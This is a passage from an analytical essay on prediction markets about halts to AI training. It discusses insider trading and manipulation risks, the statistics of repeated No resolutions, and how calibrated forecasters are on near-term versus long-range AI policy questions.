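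The 2023 market only partly supports this argument. Several insiders knew the release date a week ahead, yet the price was still too low when the statement appeared. Insiders make money by buying before the price is right, so they gain by keeping it wrong for as long as they can.

There can also be good reasons for secrecy. The Center for AI Safety asked the market's creator to delete it because an early leak could have spoiled the announcement, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets for that reason and kept it open. A laboratory that stops training because of a security flaw would have a stronger case for staying silent while it fixes the flaw. Landymore (2026) raises the same objection about war in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*. Fairness is also a concern, because the insiders won money from people who could not have known what the insiders knew.

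Manipulation is a greater danger, because some insiders can cause the event. Fortune (2026) reported that when Kalshi listed contracts on flight cancellations in July 2026, sceptics warned that airport workers might collude to cancel a flight. Stopping one training run may be enough to resolve Kalshi's AI contract to Yes, so an engineer who held Yes could raise a false alarm. An engineer who held No would have a reason to keep quiet about a real problem, which is worse because it could leave a dangerous run going.

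Kalshi's rules forbid the laboratories' employees from trading, but the market's small size probably deters them more. An employee who managed to buy 2,000 Yes shares at an average of 25 cents would make $1,500 if the market resolved Yes, a poor reward for risking a job at a leading AI company. Prices in halt markets therefore probably reflect little inside knowledge, so a low price is only weak evidence that no company is preparing to stop.

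### What a run of No outcomes proves

At least nine questions about halts or limits on AI have resolved No, or almost certainly have. Manifold's *Will OpenAI or DeepMind make a public announcement*, on delaying research for safety, resolved No with 101 traders. The others are the three parts of the question by jleibowich and will_aldred, the two Metaculus questions on company stops and joint commitments, two questions about US limits on training or computing power, and Polymarket's 2025 contract on a federal AI law. This record doesn't necessarily mean that anyone who gave such events a 10% chance was badly wrong.

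If *n* independent questions each have a 10% chance of resolving Yes, the chance that all of them resolve No is 0.9^*n*. For nine questions that is 39%, so nine Nos in a row would be unremarkable. The chance first drops below 5% at 29 questions. If the true chance of each event is 5%, it takes 59 questions to get below 5%.

These questions are also far from independent. The three parts of the 2023 question concerned Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind over the same 15 months, and news of a dangerous capability at one of them would probably have affected the others. In the extreme case, every question would resolve Yes if a single catastrophe with a 10% chance occurred, and No otherwise. The chance of every question resolving No would then be 90%, regardless of the number of questions.

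The nine No results slightly favour the sceptics. Each No is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, times as likely if the true chance is 1% than if it is 10%, so nine independent Nos are about 2.4 times as likely. A single Yes would be 10 times as likely at 10% as at 1%. The suspensions of August and September 2026 could produce a Yes if Kalshi counts them, although its contract covers much smaller events than a halt.

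### Accuracy on near-term questions

Forecasters have a good record on questions that resolve soon. Kalshi's prices follow the actual frequency of events fairly closely despite the long-shot bias. Bürgi and colleagues found that the average error shrinks on each of a market's last ten days and drops steeply on the final one. Burch notes that users of the older exchange Intrade correctly predicted 49 of the 50 states in the 2012 presidential election.

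Such results do not show whether forecasters can tell a 2% chance from a 6% one, because checking that takes a very large number of questions. Suppose a site gives 100 independent events a 5% chance each. If it is right, about five should happen, but anything from two to nine would be unsurprising. A true rate of 3% or 7% could produce similar results. Sites get enough questions by pooling elections, sports, prices and other topics, but a forecaster can be well calibrated across that mixture and still be consistently wrong about AI policy.

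The good record is most relevant to halts that would need visible preparation. A statute has to pass both chambers of Congress and a treaty has to be negotiated, so with two months left forecasters can usually see that neither is close. Companies can stop much more suddenly, as OpenAI did with some of its training in August 2026.

Forecasts of halts many years away have hardly any track record. Nobody has tested a large set of eight-year forecasts about AI treaties, and the evidence from Kalshi covers only the last ten days before markets close. Metaculus' 0.1% for the final two months of 2025 came from 133 forecasters and covered a short period, for which forecasts are usually accurate. Manifold's 23% for a moratorium before 2034 came from nine traders, and reluctance to tie up stakes for years could by itself have kept it at that level.
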